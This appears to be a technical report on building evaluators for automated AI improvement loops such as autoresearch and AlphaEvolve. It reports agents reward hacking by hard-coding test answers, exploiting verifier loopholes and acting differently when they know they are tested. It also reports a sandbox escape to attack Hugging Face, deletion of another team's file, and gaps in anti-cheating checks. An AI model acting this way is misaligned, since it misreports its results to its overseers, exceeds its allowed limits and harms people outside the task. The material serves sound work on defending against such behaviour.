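# Evaluation infrastructure for automated improvement loops: scoring functions, regression suites, sandboxes and their limits

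## What an automated improvement loop is and what it needs from its evaluator

An automated improvement loop repeatedly proposes a change to an AI system, runs the changed version, scores it, and keeps or discards the change without a person deciding each step. The part that proposes changes is the optimiser. Today it is usually an agent, meaning a language model that can edit files and run commands as well as write text. A candidate is a changed version that has not yet been scored. The evaluator consists of the programs, data and settings that run a candidate and return its score, and its scoring function is the rule that turns the candidate's behaviour into a number. These loops are attractive because they offer inexpensive engineering work that needs no supervision. But if nobody looks at most of the changes, the evaluator alone determines which of those changes count as improvements.

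### The cycle

The simplest well-known case is Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), a small public code repository in which an agent tries to improve the training script of a small language model on a single graphics processor. The design has three files. The first prepares the data and holds the evaluation code. The second contains the model and its training procedure, about 630 lines, and the agent may change anything in it. The third is a page of plain-English instructions, written by a person, on how to conduct the research. During a run, the agent may not edit the first file, install new packages or alter the evaluation (techntrek, 2026). Its only goal is to lower validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on. Counting per byte keeps scores roughly comparable when the agent changes the model's vocabulary.

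In each cycle, the agent comes up with an idea, edits the training script, trains the model and reads the score. If the score falls (lower is better), the edited script becomes the current version and the next idea builds on it. Otherwise, the agent restores the old script and tries something else. *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, from Garry's List, charts a run of 83 experiments in which the agent kept 15 changes, including a halved batch size and a short warm-up at the start of training.

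In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) applied the design to a real product, an application that checks whether people have memorised passages of the Quran. The agents had to write a program that identifies the verses in an error-prone speech transcript. They were told to test one idea per experiment, save a copy of the code before each measurement, and return to the previous copy unless the score improved. A run ended after 30 experiments, an hour, or about 15 experiments without progress. A person can use the saved copies to replay the run's history afterwards.

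The editable file can be a training script, an application, a prompt, or the harness, which is the code around a model that controls its prompts, tools, memory and search. Loops also work on whole training recipes. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents work on three recipes for a total of 1,197 trials, during which no person chose a proposal or repaired a failure. The loop kept 45 changes. Another 592 trials ran properly but improved nothing, and the other 560 failed, for instance by crashing or by breaking a limit on size, time or accuracy.

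Before each proposal, those agents read a log of earlier ideas, scores and crash reports. The feedback signal is the scores and messages that the optimiser sees while it works, and the selection signal is the score that decides which candidate survives. Autoresearch uses the same number for both, though other loops need not. Feedback greatly improves the search. In control runs of 200 trials each, agents found 16 improvements with the log and 3 without it. The log also gives agents information about how the evaluator behaves, including its flaws.

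AlphaEvolve, Google's agent for discovering algorithms, is a second type of loop. Autoresearch carries a single current version forward, whereas AlphaEvolve works through successive generations of candidate programs. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, the user supplies code that already runs correctly and the metrics for scoring the programs evolved from it. Askarbekuly and colleagues point out that this design assumes a human expert has already worked out which metric to use. That is a fair assumption for some mathematical problems, but a large one for most things people want from software.

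### Why a sound test can be an unsound target

An evaluator that is adequate for testing one system can still fail when a loop optimises against its scores. Suppose the current version of a system deserves 70 points out of 100 and scores 70. The optimiser proposes five candidates. The evaluator wrongly gives credit for answers copied from an example file, and one of the candidates, D, copies them.

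| Candidate | Real quality | Evaluator's error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 0 | 71 |
| B | 69 | +1 | 70 |
| C | 73 | −1 | 72 |
| D | 66 | +9 | 75 |
| E | 70 | 0 | 70 |

The loop keeps the candidate with the highest score, so it picks D every time, recording a gain of five points while making the system four points worse. This happens even though the evaluator scores the other four candidates to within one point of their true values, which most people would call decent accuracy. The error also affects later rounds. The version to beat now has a score of 75, so it can't be replaced by C, the best of the five, or by any later candidate accurately scored below 75.

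Random measurement noise has a similar but milder effect. Suppose every candidate is exactly as good as the current version, and scores are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of five scores will be about 1.2 points too high, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. A loop can therefore report steady progress when nothing has improved. Repeating each measurement and averaging the results reduces this error, but not D's nine undeserved points, which recur on every repeat.

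The example also makes the evaluator's job easier in one respect, because D's edit exploits the flaw only by chance. A real optimiser uses the feedback to choose its edits, so once copying has raised the score, the feedback favours more copying.

### Proxies, Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Almost every score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people actually want. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) gives user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation, and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on pieces of a program) as a proxy for working code. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops tracking what it was designed to measure once people or programs optimise it. There are formal results on when a proxy allows this, but the informal version is enough to explain candidate D.

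Reward hacking means raising the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. The US standards agency NIST uses the term for models that learn unintended solutions that earn a high reward during training. An early example from Rogero's survey is a simulated boat that learned to circle and collect bonus items instead of finishing its race. Reward hacking doesn't require an intention to deceive. In another case from the survey, models trained to spot pneumonia in chest scans learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients. The models did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

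In a case from early 2026, OpenAI used a reward model (a model that scores outputs during training) to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to score outputs that mentioned goblins and gremlins above similar outputs that didn't, and models trained on those scores mentioned creatures more often. OpenAI then trained further models on their outputs, which created a feedback loop, and several versions ended up fixated on goblins. OpenAI didn't intend this and wasn't measuring it at first.

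Reward hacking occurred in the Quran experiment, which used the same kind of improvement loop as autoresearch. Askarbekuly and colleagues gave two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, three runs each on the same task, scored so that lower is better and an empty program gets 2.0. Claude's programs averaged 0.078 and Codex's 0.007, so Codex won by a factor of about ten on score alone. All six programs used the same general method, but each Codex program also had between 19 and 41 verse numbers written directly into its code. These were largely memorised answers to particular test recordings, and the Claude programs contained none. The agents could not edit the scoring code, but they could see the answers, which was enough to make reward hacking possible.

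In a second study, the same team hid some of the test data from the agents and closed three other gaps. The memorising stopped and the tenfold difference disappeared. Because the team made all four changes at once, the result doesn't show which one was responsible, and three runs per agent on one task are weak evidence about either product in general. The study does show that an ordinary, accidental weakness in an evaluator can account for nearly all of an apparent lead.

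### How often agents cheat

The best current figures suggest that reward hacking is too common for developers to build the loop first and deal with the odd bad candidate later. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, includes the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 8.0% to 19.5% for Google's Gemini 4 models, 16.6% to 44.1% for four models with openly published weights, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small differences in rank mean little, but the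 gap between 1% and 60% is still meaningful.

Choosing the most honest model helps, but even a 0.8% cheating rate can matter over many experiments. If that rate applied independently to each experiment in a loop, a run of 83 experiments would have about an even chance of containing at least one cheat, and a run of 300 would have a 91% chance. These figures are only an illustration, because Gray Swan's scenarios are not loop experiments. Still, the loop keeps high-scoring results, so it would keep a cheat that succeeded in producing a high score.

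Conditions inside a loop seem to be worse than average. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 33% of agents cheated in the first round when told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A simple improvement loop has roughly the same rule. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. Vaid studied teams of agents rather than improvement loops, but a loop that shows its optimiser a log of past trials gives it similar examples to copy.

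Measured cheating rates can also be too low. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats the rates from its own automated monitor as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating. Models may also cheat less when they think they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment built to tempt it, but in only 7% after one added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark. The previous version's rate barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and it covers one environment. If the result holds up, a low cheating rate on a recognizable test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in an unattended run.

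Telling the agent not to cheat is worth doing, but it does not reliably prevent cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models increasingly strict written instructions against cheating on security exercises, and the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still cheated under the strictest wording, and four cheated more with instructions than without. Waiting for better models is not a safe alternative, because Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models hack more or less often. Whoever builds the evaluator therefore has to assume that some candidates will be cheats.

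### What "safely" has to mean

An engineer who reports that a loop improved a system safely is making three separate claims: the measured gain is real, the system lost nothing that people valued, and the run affected nothing outside its bounds. Any one of these can be false while the others are true, and each depends on different parts of the evaluation infrastructure.

Whether the gain is real depends on the scoring function and on two safeguards against its errors: a held-out set of test cases that the optimiser never sees, and an acceptance rule that fixes the conditions a candidate must meet before it replaces the current version. Codex's memorised verse numbers made the program's score misleading, though the program broke no other feature and damaged no other system. The candidate must also play no part in its own measurement. In one of the tasks that Ning and colleagues used, which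 was to train an image classifier faster, a script outside the editable code measured the time so that a candidate could not report a false one.

A real improvement in one quality may not be worth the loss in another. For example, a training recipe can finish sooner by producing a less accurate classifier. Ning and colleagues therefore rejected any candidate whose mean accuracy fell below 96%, however quick it was. That threshold protects one quality that the researchers already knew to be at risk. A regression suite protects a broader range by testing each candidate on things the system already does properly, but it can only detect losses that somebody thought to write a test for.

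The last claim depends on the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what running code can read, change and reach. Two examples show failures that no scoring function would have prevented. Faisal reports that in one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent told to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. A score based on free space would have gone up. A much larger failure came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their offline sandbox and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to find a way to cheat on the test.

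The reliability of the score also depends on the sandbox. In the Quran experiments, one agent read a sibling run's work through version-control files that the two runs shared. A leak like this causes measurement error, because a high score may belong to another run's program.

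## What a scoring function must provide

Most people who run an improvement loop have to write its scoring function themselves. When Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026, it left them to write the evaluator. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) explains that the evaluator runs on the customer's own machines, whether a laptop or a supercomputer. AlphaEvolve sends it candidate programs and receives scores back. According to Google's documentation, the evaluator must compute these scores without a person. A score must rise whenever the candidate truly improves, be the same each time for the same candidate, separate candidates finely enough to guide the search, and take little enough computation to be run hundreds or thousands of times.

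### A number without a person

AlphaEvolve cannot search on a problem if a person has to judge each solution by hand, according to Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*. The reason is mostly the number of candidates. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* gives a default budget of 100 candidates per run and a maximum of 100,000. At five minutes each, a reviewer would need a full working day for 100 candidates and about four working years for 100,000. The need for automatic scoring also excludes tasks that require manual experiments, which *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the white paper that introduced the system, puts outside its scope.

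Google Cloud lists four ways to get an automatic score:

- Direct calculation applies a formula to the candidate's output, such as the total cost of a delivery plan.
- A performance test runs the candidate on the hardware it is meant for and measures its speed or memory use.
- A deterministic surrogate replaces something expensive or noisy with a stand-in, often a simulation that replays fixed scenarios.
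- Out-of-sample validation trains or fits whatever the candidate produces and scores it on data kept out of the training.

The last of these is the usual choice when the loop is improving an AI system. *Evolving LLM fine-tuning hyperparameters with AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, for example, describes a search over the settings for fine-tuning a small language model, guided by the model's error on data not used for training. The search repeatedly selects settings using this data, so Google Cloud tells users to check the winners again on separate held-out data.

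Some goals fit none of the four. People can often say which of two summaries reads better without being able to write a formula for it, and for such cases Google Cloud suggests conjoint analysis. An expert picks the better output in each of a set of pairs. A logistic regression then finds weights for measurable features of the outputs, so that the output with the higher weighted total is usually the one the expert picked. If *x*_A and *x*_B are the feature lists of two outputs and *w* is the list of weights, the model's probability that the expert prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−*w*·(*x*_A − *x*_B))). The weighted total *w*·*x* becomes the score.

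This turns a few hours of human judgement into a fixed function that a computer can apply thousands of times. But the weights describe only the expert's choices among outputs the expert saw. A search that keeps increasing *w*·*x* will soon produce outputs unlike any of those, and a quality that has no feature doesn't affect the score. Google Cloud still prefers the fitted function to live grading by a language model, which it considers slow, noisy and easy to exploit.

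### The right order and the same answer

The scores must rank candidates correctly, or the loop will discard improvements and build on changes that made the solution worse. Google Cloud asks for a monotonic score, one that rises whenever the solution improves. AlphaEvolve always maximises the score, so users negate any quantity that should be small, such as delay.

No proxy can meet this requirement literally, because a score can only be monotonic over the cases it measures. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano et al., 2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, one of which shows the difficulty. The task, adapted from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was to cover a square grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible while leaving exactly one uncovered cell in every row and column. The prompt asked for a method that works for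 every grid size. The evaluator scored grids correctly, but it covered only those whose side is a perfect square (4, 9, 16 and so on). AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for all of those sizes and performed inconsistently on the others.

Repeatability, which keeps a lucky measurement from displacing a better version, is easier to arrange. It is harder for speed tests because other activity on the machine affects the timings. Google Cloud recommends doing warm-up runs and then taking the best of several timings, which makes sense because interference almost always slows a program down. Quality should not be scored this way, because taking the best of several attempts rewards erratic candidates over steady ones.

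Fixed random seeds also make a score repeatable by giving every candidate the same sequence of "random" test conditions, but they don't make the score accurate. If the 20 simulated scenarios happen to be unusually easy for one kind of program, they will be easy for it every time, and a long search will find that kind of program.

### Fine enough to climb, cheap enough to repeat

Suppose a loop is improving a program that plays a game, and the score is the number of matches it wins out of ten. Most small changes to a weak player leave it with zero wins, so the loop can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* calls this a plateau and recommends adding a finer measurement, in this case points scored within matches:

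score = matches won + *w* × (points scored ÷ points possible)

If a player's score is its number of wins plus a weight *w* times its fraction of the points, *w* must stay below 1. The fraction can't exceed 1, so one extra win then always outweighs any difference in points. With *w* = 5, a player with six wins and 40% of the points scores 8, while a player with five wins and 85% of the points scores 9.25, and the loop starts to select players that collect many points but lose matches.

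Mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve also favor fine-grained scores. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025), which covers results in computational complexity, calls for a verifier with a smooth scoring function because the number of possible structures grows exponentially with the length of their description. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), fixed code decides whether a candidate is correct and usually also measures how far it is from correct.

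The most direct comparison comes from Georgiev and colleagues, who used AlphaEvolve to look for seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius that all touch one another. For each pair, they squared the difference between the actual distance of the two axes and the distance at which the cylinders would touch, then added these squares to get a total error. They report that using this continuous score instead of counting the touching pairs made the search faster and more successful. Within two hours AlphaEvolve had reduced the total error to around 10⁻²³.

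The optimiser is a language model, so the scores also have to be in a form it can interpret. Google Cloud warns that a model may miss the tenfold difference between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸, and suggests rescaling scores to a range such as 0 to 100.

Google Cloud recommends keeping each evaluation to roughly ten minutes or less, because longer evaluations leave room for fewer candidates. A run can last at most seven days with at most 30 candidates in progress at once, which allows about 30,000 ten-minute evaluations. To use the full allowance of 100,000 candidates, the evaluator would have to average about three minutes. Novikov and colleagues say that using around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate is feasible, but only if many machines share the work. Fitting 100 hours into ten minutes takes 600 machines. A developer with one machine usually has to accept a cruder score, which causes many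 of the problems described in the rest of this section.

### Several goals in one score

Real systems have more than one goal, and the simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum. The weights need care even when nobody is gaming the score. Suppose the score is accuracy minus delay in milliseconds. A program with 90% accuracy and a delay of 120 milliseconds scores 0.9 − 120 = −119.1. One with 10% accuracy and a delay of 118 milliseconds scores higher, at −117.9. Google Cloud recommends dividing each measurement by its starting value before weighting it. If the first program is the starting point, it scores 1 − 1 = 0 and the second scores about −0.87, so the more accurate program ranks first.

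Google Cloud advises against using ratios as an alternative to choosing weights. When accuracy is divided by delay, a candidate can get an enormous score just by bringing the delay close to zero.

After rescaling, the developer still has to choose the weights. They set how much of one good thing the developer will give up for another, and few developers know this in advance. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that AlphaEvolve may concentrate entirely on one part of the sum that is easy to raise. It suggests lowering that part's weight, which may take two or three trial runs to get right.

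The other approach is to keep the measurements separate. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every measurement and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that nothing dominates, so switching from one to another to improve one measurement always worsens at least one other. When an evaluator returns several named scores, AlphaEvolve keeps the best program for each, tracks the front, and draws the parents of new candidates from a varied selection. Novikov and colleagues found that optimising several measurements often improved the result even when the user cared about only one of them, perhaps because programs that do well in different ways give the model more varied examples.

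A front can hold candidates that no weighted sum would ever choose. Suppose three candidates score (100, 0), (0, 100) and (45, 45) on two goals. With any weights that add up to 1, the balanced candidate gets 45 and at least one of the others gets 50 or more. Yet many people would want the balanced one. A developer can find it by requiring a minimum score on one goal, say 40 on the second, and maximising the other. Ning and colleagues did this with their 96% accuracy threshold. Repeating the search at several thresholds traces out the front.

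Google Cloud recommends no more than three to five measurements, because with more, almost every program is the best at something. In a simple calculation where 100 candidates get independent random scores, the Pareto front contains on average about 5 of them with two measurements, 44 with five and 94 with ten. Real measurements are correlated, so the front usually grows more slowly, but selecting 94 candidates out of 100 eliminates very few. Separate scores also don't protect against cheating, because a candidate that exploits a flaw in any one measurement can rank first on it and become a parent.

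### Penalties and gates

Some requirements should not be traded off against other goals. A program that returns wrong answers is useless however fast it runs, and an agent that breaks a privacy rule shouldn't be able to make up for it with better writing. A scoring function can handle such requirements with a penalty, which lowers the score for each violation, or with a hard gate, which fails any violator regardless of its other merits.

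Suppose the score is quality minus 5 points per violation. One candidate has quality 80 and no violations. Another has quality 95 and two violations, and later in the run the optimiser finds a third with quality 120 and two violations.

| Candidate | Quality | Violations | Score with penalty 5 | Score with penalty 10 | Score with hard gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
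| Rule-breaker | 95 | 2 | 85 | 75 | fail |
| Later rule-breaker | 120 | 2 | 110 | 100 | fail |

With a penalty of 5, the rule-breaker beats the honest candidate by 85 to 80. Doubling the penalty puts the honest one back in front, 80 to 75, and the developer might reasonably think the problem solved. It lasts until the candidate with quality 120 turns up and scores 100. In general, a candidate profits from breaking the rules whenever the quality it gains exceeds the penalty times the number of violations. A penalty therefore sets a price, and a capable optimiser keeps looking for violations that are worth the price. The hard gate removes the problem for every violation the evaluator can detect. (A violation it fails to detect passes the gate with full marks.)

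Google Cloud lists the model ignoring penalties as a known risk and recommends raising the penalty substantially. If that fails, it suggests telling the model that rule-breaking solutions are invalid regardless of score. Google Cloud is firmer on its page about choosing a target, where it says correctness should be a hard gate and calls this the primary defence against gaming.

A gate makes the search harder because a candidate that narrowly breaks one rule gets the same failing score as a candidate that breaks every rule. The optimiser therefore has no gradient to follow towards a valid solution. This matters most near the boundary between valid and invalid candidates, where the best solutions often lie. For example, the tightest packing of shapes in a box has shapes that touch, and a program that uses all of its allowed memory is on the verge of exceeding the limit. Rounding errors add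 to the problem, because an evaluator that requires exact contact may reject a correct packing over a difference in the twentieth decimal place.

Google's pages give conflicting advice on this point. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends soft penalties even for hard constraints, based on how close the candidate is to being valid. Under this advice, a program that passes four out of five tests should get 0.8, because AlphaEvolve would ignore it if the result were blank. This helps the search, but an engineer who carelessly combined it with other advice in the same documentation could end up ranking broken programs above correct ones. For example, if correct programs are scored by minus their delay in milliseconds, they all score below zero, so a broken program with 0.8 beats them all.

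The two pieces of advice are compatible if the penalties are large enough. When quality can only range from 0 to 100, a penalty of more than 100 for the first violation puts every candidate that breaks a rule below every candidate that doesn't. Smaller differences among the invalid candidates can still show which are closer to being valid. Georgiev and colleagues used this approach for a problem that involved choosing as many whole numbers as possible up to some limit without any two of them breaking a certain rule. The score was the fraction of the numbers chosen, which can't exceed 1, minus the number of offending pairs, so a positive score guaranteed a valid set. For packing problems, they used a penalty proportional to the overlapping area, set so that no locally best arrangement could contain an overlap. For the tiling problem, they combined the two methods. Overlapping tiles received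 an infinite penalty, while each row or column with the wrong number of gaps received a finite one.

This works only where quality has a known maximum. Otherwise, the evaluator needs an explicit rule that ranks every valid candidate above every invalid one before considering quality. Partial credit is also less useful in a loop like autoresearch, which builds only on its current version. If that version is valid, an invalid candidate never replaces it, however close it is to being valid. The agent can still learn from error messages, so a strict gate loses little in such a loop if its messages are informative.

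### Cheap checks before expensive ones

An evaluation cascade runs a series of tests, starting with those that need the least computation, and stops as soon as a candidate fails one. In AlphaEvolve, as Novikov and colleagues describe it, a candidate moves on to harder test cases only if its results were promising on all the earlier ones. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* divides the work into three stages. Validation checks the code for syntax errors and security problems without running its main logic, and a candidate that fails receives a large fixed penalty, such as minus one trillion. Verification runs the program in isolation and counts how many correctness tests it passes. Evaluation, the last stage, measures the performance that the user wants to improve.

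Screening candidates with a quick test first can save a lot of machine time. Evaluating 1,000 candidates for ten minutes each takes 167 hours. A ten-second screen of all 1,000 takes under three hours, and if it lets through the best tenth, the full evaluation of those 100 takes another 17.

A cascade's effect on the results depends on the kind of screen it uses. Code that doesn't parse would have failed the full evaluation too, so discarding it early loses nothing. But a screen that predicts the final score from a measurement that takes less compute can discard good candidates. For example, a loop that improves training recipes might screen each one by its results after the first 5% of training. Recipes that improve quickly and then level off will pass, while those that start slowly and end up better will fail. The best candidates may then never reach the full evaluation, however accurate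 it is. The bias also builds up over the run, because the survivors become the parents of the next generation and the optimiser can use information about which kinds of change pass.

A screen that passes a bad candidate wastes ten minutes, but one that rejects a good candidate loses it and everything the search might have built on it. This is a reason to make the screen lenient, and to run the full evaluation on a random sample of the rejected candidates anyway. A sample of 20 probably won't recover the best candidate, but it will show whether the screening score and the full score agree on the rejected candidates.

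A fast test can also pass candidates it should reject. In a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast verifier that used ordinary rounded arithmetic, which they call leaky, with a slower one that used exact fractions. A leaky test works well as a first stage if an exact test soon follows. It is risky as the only guide for a long search with one exact check at the end, because by then every surviving candidate may be passing only because of the leaky test's errors.

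### Loopholes in AlphaEvolve's own verifiers

A scoring function can be flawed even in mathematics, where the goal has an exact definition. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem. They attribute it to verifiers that checked a condition only at sample points when it had to hold everywhere, and to unreliable answers from cheap language models used in some experiments.

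The team's first problem for AlphaEvolve was to find a function that scores well on a certain ratio of integrals. The evaluator estimated the integrals numerically by sampling the function at finitely many points, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. Every time, it eventually found a wildly irregular one that exploited errors in the numerical integration to get an impossibly high score. In hindsight, the team would have allowed only step functions with steps of fixed width, whose integrals a computer can calculate without sampling.

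A second case is more instructive because the arithmetic was correct. The problem asks for the smallest possible proportion of triangles in a large network, given the proportion of pairs of points that are joined. Alexander Razborov had already proved the exact answer, which is a curve. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks, each of which gives one point on or above the curve. The evaluator joined neighbouring points with straight lines and scored the area underneath, with smaller areas better. But the curve bulges upwards in places, where a straight line between two valid points can pass below it, through combinations that no network can have. AlphaEvolve spaced its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and got a smaller area than the one under the proven curve.

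A new evaluator fixed the problem by avoiding optimistic estimates. From each point, it drew a flat line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right. It is easy to prove that the true curve never rises above these lines, so the area beneath them is at least the true area. With the new score, the search converged on the correct curve.

Both AlphaEvolve papers contain other examples of rounding against the candidate. For a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that fits round a corner, Georgiev and colleagues estimated the volume of their best shape at 1.84 but claimed only the 1.81 they could prove. When AlphaEvolve searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, Novikov and colleagues rounded every number in a candidate to the nearest whole or half before checking it, so that no method could pass because of small numerical errors.

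The team could recognise both exploits because they knew a theoretical limit that no valid answer could beat. Few engineering projects have a theorem like Razborov's, but many have some limit. For example, accuracy can't exceed 100%, and a program can't finish before it has read its input. A score beyond such a limit proves that the evaluator is wrong, and checking for one takes almost no effort.

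### The documented checks

Google's documentation recommends several further checks against exploitation, most of them on Google Cloud's page about reward hacking. The documentation gives no figures for how often these checks work, so the assessments below are judgements based on how each one operates.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Run the candidate twice on the same input and compare the outputs | Scores that depend on a lucky random draw | Cheats that repeat exactly, such as memorised answers |
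| Flag suspiciously short run times | Answers written into the code in place of a computation | Memorised answers mixed with real work, or a cheat that adds a delay |
| Fix the evaluator's random seeds | Luck in the choice of test conditions | Candidates tuned to those particular conditions |
| Search the code for forbidden operations before running it | Many attempts to inspect or rewrite the evaluator | Exploits that need only permitted operations |
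| Check that code outside the editable block is unchanged | Direct edits to the fixed part of the program | Changes the candidate makes while it runs |
| Keep the scoring code where the model can't see it | Exploits that come from reading the rule | Exploits that come from trial and error |
| Re-score the winners on held-out data | Memorised or leaked test cases | Mistakes that both evaluations share |

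The check that runs a candidate twice will also reject many legitimate search programs, because they use random numbers and may not fix their own seeds. The timing check assumes that a program which finishes in microseconds has probably just looked up the answer. It would have caught a program containing only memorised answers, but it would probably have missed the Codex programs in the Quran experiment, which mixed memorised answers with real matching work.

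The search for forbidden operations parses the candidate's code into a syntax tree and looks for certain names, such as the Python commands that run text as code. Such a list blocks only what its author thought of. Google Cloud's has seven entries and omits *open*, the Python command for reading a file. The check is still worth having because it takes a fraction of a second, but the sandbox has to keep the candidate away from the answers.

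None of the first six checks would have stopped the triangle exploit. AlphaEvolve's points were ordinary numbers that came from valid networks. The program could have produced them twice, in a normal amount of time, without using a forbidden command or changing the evaluator. Secrecy didn't help much either. The team had told AlphaEvolve only to supply 100 lists of numbers, without saying what problem they were for. Re-scoring the winner would have helped only with a different scoring method, because the same straight lines would have given the same impossible area.

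Georgiev and colleagues checked results with a second method on some of their other problems. When AlphaEvolve arranged thin triangles to overlap as much as possible, a geometry library computed the area they covered, and the team checked it by sampling large numbers of points and counting how many fell inside. For a problem about the size of polynomials on a circle, they searched with a moderately fine set of sample points, then tested the results on a finer one. The finer set guards against peaks that fall between the original points, but it would repeat any mistake in the formula. The area check is stronger in that respect, because counting points and computing the area geometrically are unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

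## Language models as judges inside the loop

A program can compute an area or count passed tests, but it can't compute whether a contract review is good. Two lawyers may correct the same clause in different words, and a test that compares text would fail one of them. According to Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, grading by code is fast and repeatable but rejects valid answers that its author didn't expect. Human experts set the standard, but they are slow and expensive. The middle option is a model judge, a language model that reads an output and grades it, usually against a rubric (a written list of criteria). Loops that grade hundreds of explanations, contract edits or code reviews usually use one. The guide recommends code wherever it is adequate. For model judges, it recommends a separate judge for each quality, checked against human experts and allowed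 to answer "Unknown".

### Noise, bias and the optimiser

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise changes from one grading to the next, and it mostly slows an optimiser down. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a small language model to write Python and corrupted the feedback on purpose. For a random fraction *p* of the problems, they swapped passes and fails for every answer in the batch. Each swap teaches exactly the opposite lesson, so on average the lesson keeps (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p* of its strength. At *p* = 20% that leaves 60%, still pointing the right way, and the model scored within about one point of a model trained on clean results. (The margin of error ran from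 2.9 points worse to 1.8 better.)

A bias that adds the same half point to every output does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. A bias is dangerous when it depends on something the optimiser can put into the output. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty scoring and concluded that an error's frequency matters less than whether a model can learn to trigger it. In one experiment they cite, a checker of arithmetic answers wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". A model trained against it reached 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for a model trained against a sound checker.

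*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) catalogues 12 types of bias in model judges. Wang and colleagues planted one bias at a time in a judge, such as a bonus for self-praise or for certain words, and trained a model against each judge. In six of eight runs, the model began to exploit the bonus after 68 to 478 training steps, and it did so sooner when the rewarded habit already tended to accompany good answers. In the other two runs it never did, perhaps because it rarely produced the habit by chance.

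### Wahi's field report

Those experiments adjusted a model's internal weights, whereas *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running loops that rewrite prompts, mostly for commercial legal work. The loops went through about fifty iterations on ten suites of test cases. Nine suites covered legal and commercial documents, and in the tenth the task was to rate the quality of 54 code repositories from 1 to 5. Wahi counts eleven ways the scoring failed, although the catalogue has twelve entries, and groups them into four classes.

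| Class | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Judge bias | High marks for tidy code with serious defects; a stray semicolon ranked above an illegal 36-month contract term; sound reasoning failed for its wording; scores written before the reasons for them |
| Faults in the scoring code | Default ratings in place of unreadable output; a crash on correct answers in an unexpected format; a word-overlap threshold that failed correct quotations |
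| Wrong reference answers | Labels inverted by a data-loading bug; a test case that demanded a full stop be flagged as a violation |
| Reward hacking | Agents reading cached answer keys; explanations stuffed with the judge's preferred terms; a judge tuned on 15 repositories that agreed with 80% of the reference scores there and 51.9% on all 54 |

The judge sometimes mistook flaws for strengths. One code library contained live passwords and discarded every error without reporting it. The judge gave it 4 out of 5, and its explanation praised the error handling as defensive.

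In one loop meant to improve a judge, an optimiser rewrote the judge's instructions, and the loop kept whichever version had the lowest mean error, meaning the average distance between the judge's ratings and the reference ratings. One edit replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose with no ratings in it, and the scoring code silently filled in a 3 for every quality. The reference ratings were closer to 3 than to the judge's usual 4s and 5s, so the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop promoted the placeholder version, which a person later discovered in an audit.

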